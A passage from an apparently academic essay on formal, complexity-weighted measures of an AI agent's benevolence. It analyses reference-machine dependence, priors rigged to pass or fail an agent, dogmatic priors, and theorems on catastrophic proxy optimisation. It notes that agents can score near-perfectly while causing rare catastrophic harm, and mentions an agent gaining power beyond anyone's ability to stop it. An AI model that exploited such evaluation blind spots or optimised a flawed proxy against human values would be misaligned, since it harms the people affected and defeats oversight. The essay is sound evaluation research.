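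For the same reason, the theorem that AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence does not imply that it has the highest benevolence score. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, so if an environment rewards it for each loan it sells, it will sell loans to people whom the debt will ruin. It would have the highest benevolence score only if its reward in every environment were exactly its situation score.

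The weights also change slightly. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the rule for assigning rewards is part of the environment, so a more complex rule makes the program longer and the weight smaller. In the benevolence version, the program has to generate what happens to people, but the standard for judging it is outside the program, so a complex standard of welfare doesn't reduce the weight.

### A lottery over situations

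In an earlier paper, Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, pointed out that the whole sum equals the agent's value in one mixed environment. Suppose that a lottery picks each environment $\mu$ with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and puts the agent there without telling it the result. The agent then has that probability of earning $b(\pi,\mu)$, so its expected score is $B(\pi)$. (If the weights sum to less than 1, the lottery sometimes picks nothing, which counts as a 0.)

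With a welfare score, $B(\pi)$ equals the score an evaluator would give the agent for the mixed environment as a single situation, but with a shortfall score the two may differ. For example, two worlds might look alike and be equally likely, but in one, pressing a button saves a patient who would otherwise die, and in the other it kills a patient who would otherwise live. The best policy for each world achieves 1, so every agent has an average shortfall score of 0.5. But no policy can average more than 0.5 in the mixture, so an evaluator who judged the mixture as one situation would give every agent full marks.

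Using shortfalls may not affect the ranking. If the evaluator subtracts each agent's shortfall from 1, the best achievable results add the same constant to every agent's total, so the ranking is the same as for welfare. The ratio version does change the ranking, because it gives extra weight to situations where little is achievable.

The mixed environment can distinguish an agent that responds to what it observes from one that replays fixed actions, which a single predictable environment cannot do. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved that for any deterministic agent and any deterministic environment, some other agent earns the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. For example, a machine that replayed a kind nurse's movements would do as well as the nurse on one fully predictable ward. It would do worse than the nurse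 if the lottery chose the ward, because the nurse can look around and adapt to whichever ward comes up.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* constructs a mixture of agents whose expected reward in every environment is the weighted average of its members' expected rewards, as if it chose one member at random at the start and imitated it. An even mixture of B and C has a weighted score of 0.6875, halfway between theirs. Its minimum is 0.5, although B and C each have a minimum of 0. Mixing agents can raise the best available minimum, but it can't raise the best available average because a mixture never has a higher weighted score than its best member.

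### Good conduct in one situation against harm in another

The weights determine how large a gain in one situation makes up for a loss in another. In the example, a gain of 0.1 in situation 1 makes up for a loss of 0.4 in situation 4. The ratios soon become extreme. A 20-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one, so raising a score by 0.001 in the shorter one outweighs a fall from the best possible conduct to the worst in the longer one. If the 20-bit environment is a tea room and the 30-bit one is a village with a well, an agent that starts serving slightly better tea can poison the well and still raise its weighted average.

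Part of the problem is the scale of the scores. An evaluator who thinks that little is at stake in the tea room can score it from 0.5 to 0.5001 and the village from 0 to 1. Even the best tea then offsets only about a tenth of the harm in the village, but good tea in enough tea rooms would still offset all the harm done at the well.

People accept such trades when the weights are realistic probabilities. A surgeon who saves seven patients in eight with a risky operation may do more good than one who chooses a safer operation and leaves all eight half cured. Ranking B above A would be justified in the same way if the agents faced situation 4 one time in eight. But the weights come from program lengths, which may not reflect how often a situation arises.

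### How few situations settle the total

An agent might behave perfectly everywhere except in one 40-bit environment, where it kills everyone. This would lower its weighted average by at most $2^{-40}$, or about one part in a trillion. No realistic test could distinguish this agent from a perfect one.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, observed that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part $\varepsilon$ of an agent's intelligence. The weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, so if the environments are put in a list, the weights after some point add up to less than $\varepsilon$. The environments after that point can therefore raise or lower an agent's score by at most $\varepsilon$. The argument's only assumption about rewards is that they are bounded, so it also holds for benevolence.

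Alexander made this an objection to the measure, arguing that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the rest. The cutoff need not be 100 bits, however. A single 101-bit environment has negligible weight, but there may be an enormous number of them, and their combined weight depends on the reference machine. A machine that required 100 dummy digits at the start of every program would put all environments above 100 bits without changing any ranking. But by Hibbard's argument, every machine has some such limit, and the infinitely many situations beyond it hardly affect the score.

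This is a serious difficulty for measuring benevolence if worlds with people in them are complex. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English text well enough to compress it to about one bit per character, so 100 bits encode only a sentence or two, even for readers who already know English. A program that produces a hospital ward and its patients from nothing would presumably need far more. Perhaps a short program could encode the laws of physics and let a universe with people in it unfold, but it would still need extra bits to specify where the agent is in that universe.

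Suppose the simplest environment with anyone to benefit takes 500 bits to describe. Situations without people would then take up nearly all the weight. If every policy gets the same score in those situations, they don't affect the ranking, but they make the total useless as a grade. The 500-bit environment can contribute at most $2^{-500}$, so the totals of a benevolent policy and a murderous one might differ only around the 150th decimal place, and no sensible pass mark could separate them.

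An evaluator could remove the empty situations and scale up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. This would make the grade readable, but the simplest inhabited worlds would dominate it, and these might contain only the most rudimentary beings that the standard of welfare recognises. An agent's conduct towards a creature with one pleasure and one pain could then count for more than everything it does among humans.

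### Whether simple situations deserve the most weight

The argument from Occam's razor is about predicting well. After seeing a drug help ten patients, one nurse acts on the expectation that it will help the eleventh, and another acts on the theory that it will poison the eleventh. Weights that favour simple worlds give the first nurse a better score. This seems right, since well-meant help based on bizarre expectations often does harm.

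However, it also means that the measure rewards intelligence. An agent can get a top welfare score only by working out what is going on in a vast range of worlds. A lifeguard robot that rescues every swimmer it sees and does nothing anywhere else would score very low, just as Deep Blue does when intelligence is measured this way. Deep Blue's low score seems fair because it is narrow, but fewer people would call the robot less benevolent because it can't do a nurse's job. An evidence score reduces the advantage of intelligence, but the robot would still lose points for helping in only a narrow range of situations.

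Simplicity weights also leave less room for bias than weights picked by hand, which can favour a preferred agent even unintentionally. Legg and Hutter argue that measuring simplicity by program length avoids defining intelligence by the standards of a particular culture or species, though they concede that the choice of reference machine can still affect the ranking. A benevolence measure keeps only part of this neutrality, because it also needs a standard for what is good for people, which program length does not provide.

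Hibbard doubted that Occam's razor applies to the intelligence measure at all. The razor favours shorter programs when an agent is looking for one that explains its observations. In the intelligence measure, the programs serve as test questions, and longer programs are harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight. An examiner who gave most of the marks for the easiest question would learn little about the best students, and luck would strongly affect the marks. Hibbard noted that a lucky first move in a simple environment may count for more than sound choices in a very difficult one.

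A situation that takes a long program to describe can still be easy, though, as in Legg and Hutter's intricate world where every policy earns the maximum. The reply is therefore strongest when the extra length describes something that matters to the choice, as it often does in morally difficult situations. For example, deciding whether to tell a patient the truth is easy when the program contains one patient and one fact, and hard when it also contains a frightened family, an earlier promise and a doubtful diagnosis. Under simplicity weights, the easy version accounts for most of the score.

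Hibbard's reply is limited because the weights in an infinite class must eventually approach zero, even if the evaluator wants to favour complex situations. Hibbard's remedy was to use a finite class with lower and upper limits on size, in which larger environments can have greater weights.

Hibbard also gave the best argument on the other side, which is that shorter programs turn up more often by chance. A series of fair coin tosses begins with a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 times and with a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. Someone who wants to weight environments by their probability of occurring may therefore give more weight to those with short programs. This is convincing if something like coin tosses decides which world an agent ends up in, but it has little bearing on an agent that a known hospital has just bought.

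### Scores below zero

On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that harms people and one that ignores them could both have a low total. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extended the intelligence measure to rewards between −1 and 1, where a negative reward is a punishment. They pair each environment with a dual, which behaves the same way except that every reward has the opposite sign. Each agent also has a dual, which acts as the agent would if it confused rewards with punishments.

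1. An agent's dual earns in any environment exactly the negative of what the agent earns in the dual environment.
2. Suppose the reference machine gives each environment the same complexity as its dual. Both then have the same weight.
3. Adding everything up, the dual agent's total is the negative of the original agent's total.
4. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual. Its total equals its own negative and must therefore be 0.

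Alexander and Hutter showed how to build such a machine. Every program starts with an extra digit that determines whether the rewards stay as they are or are reversed.

Suppose a positive score now means the agent leaves people better off than they would have been without it, and a negative score means it leaves them worse off. If the theorem carried over, a kind agent would have a positive total, its equally skilful malevolent counterpart would have the same total with a minus sign, and an agent that ignored people's welfare would get 0.

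The theorem requires the agent to see its rewards, however, and an agent does not see its benevolence score. Suppose the class pairs every world with another of equal weight that looks the same to the agent, but where whatever helps people in the first world harms them equally in the second. Every agent's scores in the two worlds then cancel, so a devoted nurse and a torturer both total 0. The measure can separate them only if agents get some evidence of how people are doing, such as what people say, and the second world reverses that evidence together with the welfare. Worlds in which apparent screams of pain express joy must also have less weight than ordinary ones.

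Even then, an agent with a total of 0 may not be indifferent. If the scores in the example run from −1 for the worst conduct to 1 for the best, A has a total of 0.2, B has 0.75 and C has exactly 0. C is as kind as possible in three situations and as cruel as possible in the simplest one, but an agent that never affected anybody would also have a total of 0. The evaluator would have to look at the separate scores to tell them apart.

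A positive total doesn't prove benevolence either, unless the machine treats each world and its dual alike. Alexander and Hutter note that one can choose a machine on which every agent has a positive score, by giving a very short program to an environment that rewards every agent with 1 whatever it does. A strongly negative total on a symmetric machine is more informative, because an agent could hardly harm people across a great range of worlds by accident. Alexander and Hutter compare such a total with getting every answer wrong in a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every answer right.

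They consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure of intelligence, since it reflects the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction. The absolute value would make no sense as a measure of benevolence, because it would rank an agent skilled at harming others alongside one skilled at helping them.

When scores can be negative, ranking agents also raises the question of how to treat risk. Alexander compared an agent with a copy that stops acting once its total reward reaches a certain level. If environments never punish, stopping can only lose reward. If they do, the cautious copy may keep what the original agent later loses, and which one ranks higher depends on how much the evaluator dislikes risk. Similarly, a volunteer who goes home after doing some good avoids later blunders but gives up the chance to do more. The weighted sum compares agents only by expected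 score, so it treats a certain gain of 0.1 as equal to an even chance of gaining 0.6 or losing 0.4.

### Alignment measures that average over paths

Research on value alignment, the study of how well behaviour or rules fit someone's values, uses similar scores and averages. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a function that gives each option a number measuring how much it promotes or demotes a given value. For a traveller who values efficiency, the number could be the negative of the trip's duration. This function is the counterpart of a situation score for a single value.

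*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) takes an average as well. It scores a norm, such as a rule of the road, within a model of possible states and the transitions between them. A path is a sequence of states that can occur when the norm is in force. If $\Pi$ is the set of such paths and $R$ says how much a given person prefers the next state to the present one in respect of some value, the norm's degree of alignment is

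$$D=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{p\in\Pi}\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{i}R(p_i,p_{i+1})$$

The formula averages the changes along each path and then averages across the paths, treating them as equally likely for simplicity. The paper suggests that an extension could weight the paths by probabilities based on the environment and the agents' policies. The result would resemble a situation score for one environment, and an evaluator would still need a rule for combining the scores from several environments.

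Gains can also offset losses within a single path. Suppose $R$ is the difference between the ratings of two successive states. The changes along a path then add up to the rating of the last state minus that of the first, whatever happens in between. A town whose rating falls from 0.5 to 0 in a famine and then returns to 0.5 gets the same score as a town where nothing changes.

### Optimising a slightly wrong score

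Any written score $\hat b$ will differ somewhat from the true one. If the evaluator only wants to grade a given agent, small errors do limited damage, because

$$\left|\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\hat b(\pi,\mu)-\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}b(\pi,\mu)\right|\leq\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\left|\hat b(\pi,\mu)-b(\pi,\mu)\right|$$

An agent's grade is off by at most the weighted average of the written score's errors for that agent. Searching for the agent with the highest grade is riskier, because the search may select the agent that the written score overrates most.

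In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove several results about such searches. In their model, people assign a value to every state of the world, and an agent optimises a proxy, a value function that training has made similar to theirs. As the agent's power grows, it concentrates probability on the states that the proxy rates highest. A proxy is catastrophic if this concentration always drives the expected human value down to its lowest possible level.

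Their first theorem covers a finite set of states whose human values differ and are all below the maximum of 1. A catastrophic proxy exists whenever the permitted share of wrongly valued states amounts to at least one state. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The proxy agrees with them except that it values the crash at 1. If all states start out equally likely, one of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe gives each state a probability proportional to $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the state's proxy value and $k$ is the agent's power. The expected human value is 0.5 without optimisation, about 0.49 at $k=1$, 0.26 at $k=10$ and less than 0.01 at $k=50$.

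The proof doesn't depend on any special feature of world states, so it also applies to a finite list of candidate agents. If no candidate has a perfect weighted score, a written measure that is wrong about only one of them can still lead people to choose the worst. The result is milder when some options are perfect. In that case, if people assign at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state.

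For a continuous world, where values vary smoothly from state to state, Cross and colleagues find no safe level of error. Even if training makes the chance that the proxy differs from human values by more than a chosen tolerance very small, a catastrophic proxy still exists unless that chance is zero. They construct one by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point. Random samples will almost never hit the spike, but a strong enough optimiser ends up on it.

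These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked function unnatural and expect that the most natural proxies that pass a strong test would fit human values well. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over proxies, and they note that a distribution based on simplicity would again depend on the choice of universal machine. They also suggest designs that optimise less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose from the best-rated share of actions instead of always taking the top-rated one.

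Another of their theorems covers a proxy that includes every good that people value but trades them off wrongly. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Such a proxy can lead to any outcome in which no good can increase without another decreasing, however little people value that outcome. The scores in different situations can be treated as the different goods. None of the agents A, B and C dominates another, so for each of them there is some rule that rewards higher scores in every situation and still ranks that agent first. For example, swapping the weights of situations 1 and 4 puts C first with 0.875 and B last with 0.5.

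## How the choice of prior decides the result

In the four-situation example, the weights came from program lengths on one reference machine. If a second machine assigns the same four programs in the opposite order, situation 4 gets the one-bit program and the weights become 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Agents B and C then swap places in the ranking, although no agent behaves differently in any situation. On a third machine, with two-bit programs for situations 1 and 4 and five-bit programs for the other two, A ranks first.

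| Reference machine | Bits for situations 1 to 4 | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0.6 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Third | 2, 5, 5, 2 | 0.3375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

(The totals in the last row are low because the weights on that machine sum to only 0.5625.)

Some agents can't come first under any choice of weights. An agent that scored 0.45 in all four situations would lose to B or C on every machine, because the average of B's and C's scores is at least 0.5 in each situation. But this limit depends on the class of situations being small, and in a rich class some choice of weights can put almost any agent first.

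No program length differs by more than two bits between the first machine and the second, so the fixed limit on such differences doesn't help much here. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how algorithmic information theory copes with the choice of machine by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. An evaluator could likewise accept only comparisons of agents that come out the same on every machine. However, if one agent does better than another in even a single situation, some machine gives that situation enough weight to put that agent ahead. The only comparisons that survive are cases of dominance, where one agent does at least as well as the other in every situation, and a rich class has hardly any of these.

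The choice of prior matters less in prediction because the predictor keeps receiving data. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) discusses the reply that different priors of this kind converge as data accumulate. A predictor with an odd reference machine makes some extra mistakes and then recovers. A weighted measure of benevolence does not recover in this way, because the evaluator adds up the scores once, using the initial weights.

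### One situation with half the weight

Hibbard proved that a reference machine can make the result depend almost entirely on a single environment. His construction works for any computable environment $\mu$ and any small number $\varepsilon$.

1. Take an ordinary universal machine and a whole number $n$ large enough that $2^{-n}<\varepsilon$.
2. On the new machine, the single digit 1 is a complete program for $\mu$.
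3. If a program starts with $n+1$ zeros, the new machine skips them and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would.
4. If a program starts with between one and $n$ zeros followed by a 1, it never produces anything.

The new machine is still universal, since it can run every old program with some zeros in front. But $\mu$ now has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have less than $\varepsilon$. With benevolence in place of reward, every policy's total satisfies

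$$\frac{b(\pi,\mu)}{2}\;\leq\; B(\pi)\;<\;\frac{b(\pi,\mu)}{2}+\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $n=7$ is enough, so eight zeros are enough to distort the measure. If two agents' scores in $\mu$ differ by 0.02 or more, the agent with the higher score in $\mu$ gets the higher total, regardless of what either does elsewhere. If $\mu$ is the tea room from the earlier example, the measure of universal benevolence mostly measures how well an agent serves tea.

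The proof uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, so it also works for benevolence, even without the richness condition. But without that condition, the evaluator may not be able to use the trick to make a particular agent look bad. This requires a situation where that agent does badly and others do well, and a narrow class may not contain one.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a similar example with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary computer fed random input prints that string with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second computer, which prints the string whenever the first input digit is 0 and otherwise behaves like the ordinary one, prints it with probability more than 1/2. Both computers are universal, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either, although most people would call the second one unnatural.

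### Building a measure to fail or pass a given agent

Leike and Hutter allow any prior that gives every environment in the class some positive weight and can be approximated from below by a program. Scaling down such a prior and giving the freed weight to any single environment in the class produces another allowed prior. In one of their environments, a first action of α leads to a reward of 1 forever and β leads to a reward of 0 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every deterministic policy that starts with α scores above 0.999 and every one that starts with β scores below 0.001, so the score depends almost entirely on the first action.

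An evaluator can make a given agent fail by looking up its first action and making that action lead to 0. Leike and Hutter use this method to show that AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$ on some version of the intelligence measure, while other policies score at least $1-\varepsilon$. Hibbard had already described an environment, based on a table of AIXI's possible behaviour in its first steps, in which another agent could beat AIXI.

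The argument depends only on AIXI's first action, so it works against any deterministic agent. Against an agent that randomises, the evaluator can use the unguessable strings described earlier. If the evaluator gives a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ to the world that rewards only the string of $k$ actions the agent is least likely to play, the agent's total is at most $|A|^{-k}+\varepsilon$.

Choosing a prior on which an agent passes is just as easy if the agent's policy is computable. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a prior on which it scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. One such prior puts weight $1-\varepsilon$ on an environment that gives the maximum reward for as long as the agent's actions match the chosen policy, and no reward after the first departure. The chosen policy then scores at least $1-\varepsilon$, and no policy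 can score more than 1.

A prior can also give all agents the same total. For this result, Leike and Hutter assume that only the first $m$ steps count. Suppose there are two buttons and each program begins with $m$ extra digits, one per step. A 0 leaves the buttons as they are, and a 1 swaps them. Every sequence of swaps has the same weight, so at each step a button is equally likely to keep its own effect or take the other's. Averaged over the swaps, the agent's actions make no difference, so every policy has the same total.

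For these results to apply to benevolence, the facts about people's welfare have to be as flexible as rewards are.

- **Failing an agent** requires a situation where its opening actions lead to disaster and some other opening does great good.
- **Passing an agent** requires a situation where following its policy keeps people well and departing from it harms them.
- **Making all agents equal** requires that for every world the class also contain its scrambled versions, in which the same actions have each other's effects on people.

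A class that lets bodies work in any computable way meets all these requirements. If the class contains only ordinary human bodies, the results hold for only some policies. An evaluator could still favour doing nothing by giving nearly all the weight to a patient who would recover untreated but die if given any drug. The evaluator could hardly find a similar weighting that favours stabbing everyone.

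An evidence score protects an agent from a rigged prior only if the evaluator judges the evidence by a separate, more sensible prior. If an agent steps into a hidden pit that it had no reason to expect, an evaluator using the rigged prior will still treat the pit as almost certain and deduct points from the agent for ignoring it.

### An agent with a dogmatic prior

So far, "the prior" has meant the one the evaluator uses to weight the scores. An agent may also have its own prior, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. The agent's prior doesn't appear in the formula for $B(\pi)$, but it can affect the total by changing what the agent does. For example, AIXI gets the highest possible intelligence score only when its prior is the same as the one in the measure.

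Suppose a robot nurse wants only its patients' welfare. It has learned to give everyone aspirin and believes that everyone will suffer forever if it ever gives anything else. Aspirin does its patients little good, but the nurse never tries another drug. Leike and Hutter called a prior with this effect dogmatic and proved that one exists for every computable policy.

Let $\pi$ be the policy of always giving aspirin and $\xi$ an ordinary prior's weighted mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter define a further environment $\nu$, which behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic mixture is

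$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the nurse keeps giving aspirin, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so its belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and its belief in $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it departs from $\pi$, it gets nothing if $\nu$ is true, so it can expect at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The nurse will therefore keep giving aspirin as long as $\xi$ predicts that aspirin will produce more than $\varepsilon$.

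With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the nurse is about 99% sure that another drug would bring disaster. Suppose aspirin offers an expected future welfare of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the right drugs would bring 0.9 if there were no disaster. The nurse correctly calculates from its beliefs that switching is worth about 0.9 × 0.0099, or 0.009, so it prefers aspirin.

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth while it follows that policy. The nurse will therefore learn exactly how little aspirin achieves, but it will never find out what the other drugs do. In another of their examples, an agent gets a reward for each digit it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior keeps it to a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts well, however,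 because threats about the distant future don't deter it.

In Leike and Hutter's construction, forcing the agent to depart from $\pi$ once could correct it, because any reward it then received would refute $\nu$. This may not work for benevolence. The nurse might believe that giving another drug causes terrible suffering somewhere it cannot see, and no observation on the ward would count against that belief.

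The dogmatic prior can lead to treatment that is much worse than useless. Leike and Hutter show that for any version of the intelligence measure, some AIXI with a different prior scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible total. They find a computable policy with a total near the minimum, then give AIXI a prior that makes it follow that policy until the remaining rewards hardly count. A worse policy requires a prior that makes the agent more afraid to deviate, because the agent will abandon any policy that it expects to produce less reward than the $\varepsilon$ in its prior.

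This also holds for an agent that maximises people's expected welfare, provided its prior can include worlds where departing from the policy does permanent harm. The agent in the earlier example that sacrifices a child each spring could be such an agent. It may have the same aim as the kindest agent in the class, yet its weighted score is terrible. A malicious agent with the same policy would get the same score.

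One remedy is to make the agent explore. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and suggest adding a method such as Thompson sampling. The agent then picks a hypothesis at random, with each one's chance proportional to how strongly the agent believes it, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The nurse would then ignore its fear about once in every hundred picks.

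Exploration may not be desirable in a robot nurse, though. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which explores enough that its average performance over time approaches the best possible, whatever the reference machine. To do so, it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It may also fall into a trap, after which even the best possible performance is poor. A robot that tried every drug on its patients to overcome the bias in its prior would hardly seem benevolent, and some of the drugs it was biased against might really be harmful.

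Another remedy is to let the agent practise on samples from the test beforehand. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that very powerful agents such as AIXI would then score well on any reference machine. Practice brings the agent's expectations closer to the evaluator's weights, so if those weights are rigged, the agent learns to do well on a rigged test.

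### Looking for a natural reference machine

A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out such strange machines, even if nobody would choose them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI's preference for simple environments is "not an arbitrary choice" and follows from first principles. Those principles may support giving more weight to shorter programs, but they don't specify the language the programs are written in. The preference for short programs is also still disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for Legg and Hutter's definition.

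Müller made the most direct attempt to find natural machines, based on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard for others to imitate. The computer that prints the million coin tosses can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single extra digit, but the ordinary one has to read the whole string to imitate it.

Müller defined a random walk between computers. A universal computer reads one random digit and from then on behaves like some computer, possibly a different one. Further digits lead to further computers, and the walk follows only those that are universal. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time spent at each computer would be a natural weight for that computer. An evaluator could then average over all reference machines without picking one.

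But the walk never settles. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which the walk moves from computer $i$ to computer $i+1$ unless the next $i$ digits are all zeros. The probability of this move is $1-2^{-i}$, which quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters at the start has at least a 28% chance of following the chain forever. The computers in the chain are slightly modified copies of one another, and Müller compares them to a virus.

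Restricting the walk to certain smaller sets of computers produces stable weights, but someone has to choose the set. Müller argues that every method will leave some ambiguity of this kind, because one can always rename the things that the programs describe. If a set of computers gives stable weights, so does the set obtained by swapping every output for another according to a fixed computable rule. The second reference machine in the example above swapped the four situations in this way, and the mathematics doesn't show which machine had the right names.

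Averaging over all machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice either, because the evaluator must still choose how to weight the machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a weighted mixture of all the universal priors for sequence prediction is itself a universal prior. The same is true for priors over environments, since an average of several sets of weights is also a set of weights.

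Young's mixture can learn from a dataset, however, and learning has the same effect as switching to a better reference machine. Its average excess error falls towards zero as the dataset grows. This suggests that an evaluator could start with almost any machine and use records of actual situations to correct the weights. But records of what people did give little evidence about the consequences of actions nobody has tried, and the heaven-and-hell examples depend on those consequences.

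### Limiting how strange the machine can be

The evaluator could instead start from an ordinary machine and allow only others that are close to it, meaning that a short program on either machine is enough to imitate the other. Leike and Hutter applied this test to their own bad machines and calculated that, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. An interpreter for one real programming language written in another would usually take far more bits, so a limit generous enough for ordinary languages would not exclude the dogmatic machine in this direction.

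In the other direction, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, of $\varepsilon$ and of the favoured policy. Limiting the length of this description excludes dogmas about very complicated policies but does little against simple ones, such as "do nothing" or "always press the left button". The description of a very cruel policy can be just as short. Leike and Hutter also object that this approach moves the arbitrary choice back to the first machine.

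*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions a related approach by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, who started with one machine and built better ones by making high-utility programs short. To apply this to benevolence, someone would have to say which programs are useful to include in the test. That may be a sensible question, but the answer will reflect the evaluator's view of which situations matter.

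Symmetry is a more promising restriction. In a practical version of the intelligence test, Legg and Veness let the first bit of each program decide whether to reverse the rewards, as on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine. This prevents the simplest kind of rigging, because a world where α leads to heaven and β to hell then has the same weight as one where α leads to hell and β to heaven.

Even under a symmetric prior, an agent that responds to what it sees can get a negative total. Suppose a nurse continues any treatment that makes a patient smile and changes any that makes the patient grimace. In one world, the patient smiles at the first dose, after which continuing kills and changing cures. In the mirror world, the patient grimaces at the first dose, after which continuing cures and changing kills. The nurse kills the patient in both. A symmetric prior can give this pair of worlds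 nearly all the weight, which makes the nurse's total strongly negative. A nurse who ignored the patient's reactions would get about zero.

### Weights that resemble the actual world

None of these restrictions uses information about where the agent will act, but Legg and Veness considered building such information into the reference machine. With a simple machine, short programs mostly produce small abstract puzzles. A complex machine could favour bizarre environments, so they thought it best to make such a machine resemble the real world. The weight of each challenge would then reflect how likely an agent is to meet it. As a compromise, they suggested a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Hibbard similarly proposed an ordinary numerical programming language, arguing that numbers describe much of the physical world.

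For their own test, Legg and Veness chose a prior that favors simple environments. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and ran several learning programs in the resulting environments. In long trials, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random action at the bottom to an approximation of AIXI at the top. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapping the order of observations and rewards did not qualitatively change the results.

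This is some evidence that a reasonable machine gives reasonable results. BF was also the first and only machine Legg and Veness tried, so they are less likely to have picked one that just happened to work well. However, all the variations were small changes to the same machine, and they still describe the dependence on the reference machine as perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. There is also no comparable experiment for benevolence. Legg and Veness found many environments from 30-symbol programs incomprehensible, and people would probably struggle to recognise a patient in one.

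Weights based on the actual world are probably best for an agent with a specific job. A hospital that wants to know how benevolently a robot nurse will act can estimate how often each kind of case comes up. Evaluators who disagree about the weights can check admission records, which would not help settle a dispute over reference machines. The nurse's conduct in a world where aspirin prevents eternal suffering would rightly count for almost nothing.

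If a hospital weights situations by how often they occur there, the result no longer describes how benevolent the agent is across all situations. A nurse that is gentle on this ward might be cruel in a prison, and if the hospital's weights leave out prisons, its total won't show this. Frequencies are also least reliable for situations that have never occurred, such as the first time an agent gains enough power that nobody can stop it. An evaluator who cares about those cases has to decide how much they count without any records.

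## How the class of situations decides the result

An evaluator who distrusts both program lengths and estimated frequencies could give all four situations in the example the same weight. Agents B and C then tie with an average of 0.75, ahead of A with 0.6. But the result also depends on which situations the evaluator includes in the table. Leaving out situation 4, where B behaves as badly as possible, would change both the averages and the minima.

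| Class | Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four situations | Average | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All four situations | Minimum | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Without situation 4 | Average | 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Without situation 4 | Minimum | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Over all four situations, no agent dominates another. Over the remaining three, B dominates both A and C, so it comes first under any positive weights. Someone who saw only the smaller table would not know that B does worse than both A and C in the omitted situation.

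Adding a situation to the class can lower an agent's minimum score but never raise it, because the situation with the old lowest score is still in the class. An average rises if the new score is above it and falls if the new score is below it. One addition can also change the minimum much more than the average. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the class has 999 situations, adding one can lower the minimum from 1 to 0 but can't change an equally weighted average by more than 0.001.

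Even with equal weights, the average depends on how the evaluator counts situations. Suppose situation 4 is an emergency on a ward, and the evaluator lists the day shift and the night shift separately, with the same scores for each. There are now five situations, and the averages are 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C. B and C no longer tie, although their behavior has not changed.

### Why no policy beats another when anything may happen

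Suppose two worlds look the same to an agent. In one, the left button feeds a hungry child and the right button takes the child's food away. In the other, the buttons are swapped. If feeding the child scores 1, taking the food scores 0 and the worlds have equal weight, every agent averages 0.5. For example, an agent that presses left with probability 0.8 scores 0.8 in one world and 0.2 in the other.

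Learning from the result of a first press helps an agent only in some classes of situations. Suppose each agent presses twice and sees the result each time, and either button may be the helpful one on either press. A stubborn agent always presses left. A learner starts with left, repeats it if it helped and switches if it harmed. A contrary agent also starts with left, but switches if it helped and repeats it if it harmed. The table shows how many of each agent's two presses help.

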